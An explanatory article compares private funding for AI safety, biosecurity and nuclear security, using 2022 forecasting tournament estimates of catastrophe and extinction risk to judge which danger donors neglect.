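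Coefficient Giving has argued that AI safety is still underfunded, partly by comparing it with climate philanthropy, which it puts at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023. But the larger sum for climate change does not show how much AI safety needs. The foundation also says its grants are now limited less by money than by a shortage of staff to assess proposals and of people to work on promising projects. It approved a $10 million grant for a new institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety within 12 days of the first conversation.

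Coefficient's biosecurity grants are much smaller but are also growing quickly, from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. In 2026, Coefficient Giving called for proposals to prevent engineered biological threats and to respond if prevention fails. The foundation supports protective masks, safer buildings, rapid treatments, and detectors that do not have to be set to look for a particular disease. Such detectors could help with a weakness of official biodefence, which was designed around lists of known agents. Few other large donors have followed. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* found that 86% of the $34 million recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 went to AI and 7%, or about $2.4 million, to biosecurity.

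Philanthropic funding for nuclear security, by contrast, shrank. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reports that the MacArthur Foundation had given the field around $20 million a year since 2015 as one of its temporary "big bets", and decided in 2021 not to continue. According to MacArthur's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone’s Final Grantees*, the closing grants came to more than $30 million between 2020 and 2023. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, expected a funding gap of about $5 million a year after that. Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security* put it at more than $7 million. Both estimates allowed for new money from Longview.

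The field had been shrinking before MacArthur announced its decision. Figures quoted in the forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* show donations falling from $83.7 million in 2018 to $33.5 million in 2020 and $27.2 million in 2021. These figures may exaggerate the fall, because a few long grants recorded in one year can inflate that year's total and foundations often report late. But MacArthur's withdrawal clearly hurt. Rachel Bronson, then president of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called it disruptive in Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*, which found that nuclear groups were struggling more than MacArthur's other former grantees.

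In April 2025, Carnegie Corporation of New York, Longview and three other donors announced up to $10.2 million for reducing nuclear dangers (*New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*, 2025). Carnegie is now the largest private funder of nuclear work, to which it has given a little over $160 million since 1983. In 2026, Coefficient gave about as much, $160 million, in a single grant to Resolution, a new AI safety organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

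The need for work on reducing nuclear risk has not fallen. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) warned that more countries may want nuclear weapons as the traditional ways of preventing their spread weaken. In 2025 it brought together former senior officials from both major US parties to propose a new strategy.

### Which danger is neglected now?

Funding has to be compared with the size of each risk, and participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament estimated the risk from all three dangers. The tournament's definition of a catastrophe was the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. Each cell gives the median estimates for the period up to 2100, first from superforecasters and then from specialists in the subject.

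| Danger | Catastrophe | Human extinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 2.1%; 12% | 0.38%; 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4%; 8% | 0.07%; 0.55% |
| Engineered disease | 0.8%; 3% | 0.01%; 1% |

Nuclear philanthropy may now be $30 million to $50 million a year, a guess based on the totals for 2016 to 2021. If so, AI safety received 11 to 19 times as much in 2025. Both groups thought AI was only about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, and the superforecasters thought AI was only half as likely as nuclear war to cause a catastrophe. On these figures, private donors neglect nuclear war more than AI, relative to the risk of either catastrophe or extinction. The funding gap will be much wider in 2026 if donors meet their targets.

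Biosecurity received at least $67 million in 2025 from Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, about an eighth of the total for AI. It is more neglected than AI on three of the four comparisons. The exception is the comparison that uses the superforecasters' extinction estimates, because they thought AI was 38 times as likely as an engineered disease to kill everyone.

Forecasters in 2022 expected slower progress in AI than has happened, so their estimates of the extinction risk from AI may be too low. If those estimates should be ten times higher, AI was the more neglected of the two risks in 2025, and the two are about equally neglected based on the funding expected for 2026. An estimate for the whole century also doesn't show when a danger will arrive, and Coefficient is spending quickly partly because it thinks transformative AI may be only a few years away.

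Government spending also changes the comparison. The US National Nuclear Security Administration had about $2.5 billion for non-proliferation work in 2024, more than all the philanthropy expected for AI safety in 2026, and governments also spend billions on biodefence. If that money is included, AI safety may still have the smallest budget of the three, depending on how much companies spend. But governments mostly spend the money on securing materials and monitoring other countries. They are much less likely to fund independent criticism of their own arsenals, so a private donor has few competitors there.

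AI safety could also lose a major funder, as nuclear work did when MacArthur stopped giving. Coefficient provided about 70% of the AI money in Manifund's figures for 2025 and should provide just over half in 2026. Moskovitz has also promised $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round. New donors may reduce this dependence, but many will owe their wealth to the industry they are trying to make safer. One estimate, made before Anthropic went public in November 2026, was that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. About 1% of what donors expect to spend on AI safety in 2026 would replace the $20 million a year that MacArthur used to give to nuclear work.
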